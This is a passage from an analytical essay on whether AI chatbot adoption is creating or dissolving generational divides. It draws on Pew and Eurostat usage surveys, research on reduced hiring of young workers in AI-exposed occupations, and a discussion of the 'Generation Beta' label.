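The gap in ChatGPT use between the youngest and oldest adults widened until 2025 and may then have begun to narrow. It fell from 48 points to 42, but this could be chance, since a change in such a gap has a margin of error of about seven points. The gap between adults under 30 and those aged 30 to 49 shrank from 17 points to six, which is harder to attribute to chance. Pew also changed its question in 2026 from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to whether they ever use it. The new wording may exclude people who tried it once and stopped, so it could have lowered the 2026 figures, perhaps more in some age groups than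 in others.

A percentage-point gap between age groups is misleading while a technology is spreading. If every group follows the same S-curve but older groups start later, the gap grows and then shrinks even though the delay stays the same, so the delay is easier to interpret. In February 2026, people aged 30 to 49 used ChatGPT about as much as people under 30 had 14 months earlier, and the delay had been about the same in 2025. People aged 50 to 64 were a little over two years behind the under-30s, and those aged 65 and over were between two and a half and three and a quarter years behind.

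These delays are short compared with a sixteen-year generational band. They can't be very long yet, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The oldest group may also level off at a lower share than the others. But people aged 30 to 49, who are mostly Millennials and otherwise Generation X, have almost caught up. Teenagers are not ahead of young adults either. EMARKETER, a market research firm, cites a Pew survey from autumn 2025 in which 59% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used ChatGPT. So there is little sign of a generational boundary between the ages of 13 and 49.

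People of different ages use chatbots somewhat differently. According to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 31% of adults under 30 and 34% of those aged 30 to 49 use them every day, and the two groups are about equally likely to use them for work. But 20% of adults under 30 have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those 65 and over. About half of users under 30 are very confident with chatbots, compared with about a quarter of the oldest users.

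Attitudes toward AI don't follow use the way Prensky's theory would suggest. Young adults use chatbots most, yet 48% of them expect AI to harm society over the next twenty years, compared with 35% of people 65 and over. Part of this gap arises because more of the older group are unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, the figures are about 52% and 44%. In every age group, 61% to 65% think AI is advancing too quickly. Events that affect everyone could produce this shared attitude, but Pew would have to repeat the question to find out whether attitudes are changing together across age groups.

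### Do education and income predict more than age?

In Europe, age again makes the largest difference. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 in the European Union used generative AI in early 2025, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. The share was 49% among people with a high level of education, 26% among those with a medium level and 22% among those with a low level. Use also differed by country, with 48% of Danes and 18% of Romanians using generative AI.

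Age and education are hard to separate in these figures. Many 16-year-olds are still at school, so they count as having little education even though they use AI a lot, which makes education look less important than it is. Older Europeans tend to have spent fewer years in education, which makes education look more important than it is. Separating the two effects would require estimating them together, as Helsper and Eynon did for the internet.

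In the same survey, 39.3% of people aged 16 to 24 used AI for school or university, compared with 9.4% of everyone aged 16 to 74 (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The figures for work were almost equal, at 15.8% and 15.1%, which Eurostat attributed to many people under 25 not having a job yet. Euronews (2026) found that students were the top users in all 25 EU countries it examined. Much of young people's lead therefore comes from being students. These figures don't show whether they will keep using AI when they finish studying in a few years.

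Eurostat first asked about AI in 2025, so its data can't show whether the gap between generations has widened. The Brussels Times headline *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* therefore claims more than the data support.

In the United States, chatbot use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). The upper-income share matches that of adults under 30, but the gap between the lower- and upper-income groups is 25 percentage points, compared with 43 between the youngest and oldest adults. If about half of adults have middle incomes and a fifth have upper incomes, income explains about 3% of the variation in use and age about 11%. Age is the better predictor, but almost nine-tenths of the variation is within age groups.

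Occupation may predict AI use at work better than age does. A 55-year-old programmer probably uses AI more than a 25-year-old gardener. Testing this would require figures on AI use among people of different ages in the same jobs.

### Fewer first jobs

AI can also affect people who don't use it, if employers hire fewer of them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by the work's exposure to AI and used November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as the starting point.

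Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown by 10% too (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). The same calculation gave a gap of 15% a year earlier. More experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the wider economy.

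The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where AI mainly helps workers with their tasks, employment was steady or rising.

Critics have offered other explanations for the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Lambert and Schindler point to remote work. Beginners are harder to train when they work from home, so employers might prefer experienced people for remote jobs, many of which are also exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they accounted for remote work, using data from Lambert and Schindler, and also when they left out technology companies and computer occupations.

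However, the gap shrank when the researchers allowed for the education that different occupations require, and it was smaller in national surveys. Some of the difference between more and less exposed occupations also began before ChatGPT. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the gap, but ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so a start that year is very early.

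### Career stage or birth cohort?

A gap that affects only workers aged 22 to 25 isn't necessarily a generational difference, because the people in that age group keep changing. Those who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 were born between late 1996 and late 2000. By June 2026, the age group consisted of people born between mid-2000 and mid-2004. The study therefore compares different people at the same stage of their careers instead of following one cohort through life.

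The most likely mechanism also depends on experience rather than birth year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. AI has learned from text, so it may be able to replace beginners whose knowledge is mostly codified. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. Beginners born in 1975 lacked tacit knowledge when they started work too, so AI might have affected them in the same way if it had existed then.

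People who enter a new occupation later in life could provide a test of whether inexperience explains why employers hire fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. If employers also hire fewer 40-year-old beginners in these occupations, the cause is inexperience. If they avoid only the young, the cause is something else about being young or about this cohort.

A career-stage effect can still turn into a cohort effect. Someone who can't get a first job as a programmer at 23 doesn't acquire the tacit knowledge that would protect her at 35. Three outcomes are possible:

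- If hiring recovers and the people who missed out catch up, the gap will have been a temporary period effect.
- If employers hire fewer beginners from every later cohort as well, but those beginners eventually find their way into good jobs, starting a career will have become harder for everyone who comes after.
- If people who looked for their first job between 2023 and 2026 are still behind at 40, while later cohorts do better, they will differ from the people on either side of them because of when they were born.

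Only the third would be a clear cohort effect, and it would not follow the existing labels. Someone born in 1998 could have found a job in an exposed occupation before ChatGPT came out, while someone born in 2003 was looking for one after hiring had fallen, yet both belong to Gen Z. The current gap also divides people of the same age, since young workers in less exposed occupations have done well. For now, a person's occupation and when they started work are more informative here than their generational label.

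### Generation Beta

New generational labels have appeared before there is anyone to study. The Australian research firm McCrindle, which popularised the name Generation Alpha for people born from 2010 to 2024, calls those born from 2025 to 2039 Generation Beta. The names follow the Greek alphabet, and each generation spans fifteen years. McCrindle expects AI to be part of Generation Beta's education, work and everyday life from the beginning.

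Nobody can test the label "Generation Beta" yet, because its oldest members were not yet two in late 2026. They will reach 17, Mannheim's age of independent judgment, in 2042, and the youngest will reach it in 2056. The label therefore combines a forecast about technology with a regular interval, much like the pulse-rate theories of the nineteenth century.

McCrindle's description of Generation Beta also assumes that growing up with AI will mean roughly the same thing for fifteen years. If Kurzweil is right that the singularity will come in 2045, the oldest members will be 20 at the time and the youngest will be five or six. Their childhoods would be very different, and the category would fail in the way the singularity argument predicts. If AI instead stabilizes by the 2030s, as electricity did once most homes had it, McCrindle's description could fit quite well, though the boundary between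 2024 and 2025 would still be arbitrary.

Labels like this can last even when the evidence is against them. Eynon, who carried out the British study with Helsper, later wrote that the idea of the digital native was still spreading in discussions of education. People use it as shorthand for the claim that schools fail young people, who can supposedly do far more with technology than adults realise. The label can harm pupils, because a teacher who assumes they are all good with AI may not help the ones who aren't.

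### Which patterns would support the inference?

The evidence so far comes from a few years of ordinary, though fast, technological change, so it can't show directly what a singularity would do. But the argument that a singularity would undo generational categories predicts different patterns from Prensky's theory, and researchers could look for them as AI advances:

| Measure | If generations are dissolving | If AI is creating a new generation |
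|---|---|---|
| Gaps in AI use between age groups | Open and close again with each new kind of AI | Stay with the same birth cohorts as they grow older |
| Attitudes and habits | Change by similar amounts at every age | Change mostly among the young, and then last |
| Differences within one band of birth years | Grow faster than the differences between bands | Stay small compared with the differences between bands |
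| People born five years apart | Have formative years as different as those of people born decades apart in the past | Have much the same formative years |
| Effects of missing a first job | Fade, because workers of every age keep having to start again | Follow the same cohorts into middle age |

The first row is weak evidence by itself. Television and mobile phones also spread from some age groups to nearly all of them, and generational labels survived both. Chatbots spread rapidly among people in their thirties and forties, as one would expect of any useful product that is cheap and easy to try. The evidence would be stronger if new tools made earlier skills useless every two or three years and older people caught up each time.

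The third row comes closest to a direct test, but it depends on a ratio that didn't change in the four-band model when change was faster but steady. Growing differences within Gen Z would therefore support the inference only if Gen Z didn't also become more different from Millennials. The inequalities would also have to last, because a short series can easily mislead. In Pew's four surveys, the share of variation in ChatGPT use explained by age nearly doubled by 2025 and then fell.

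A large and lasting break between neighbouring birth years would be the strongest evidence against the inference. If people born after about 2010 still thought about work, knowledge or friendship in a distinctive way in 2050, and nobody older had come to share their outlook despite decades of rapid change in AI, Prensky would have been right about AI, though he was wrong about the internet. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same questions for decades and publish the answers by single year of birth. Pew's age groups are unsuitable for this because a group such as 30 to 49 mixes at least two generations, and its members change every year.
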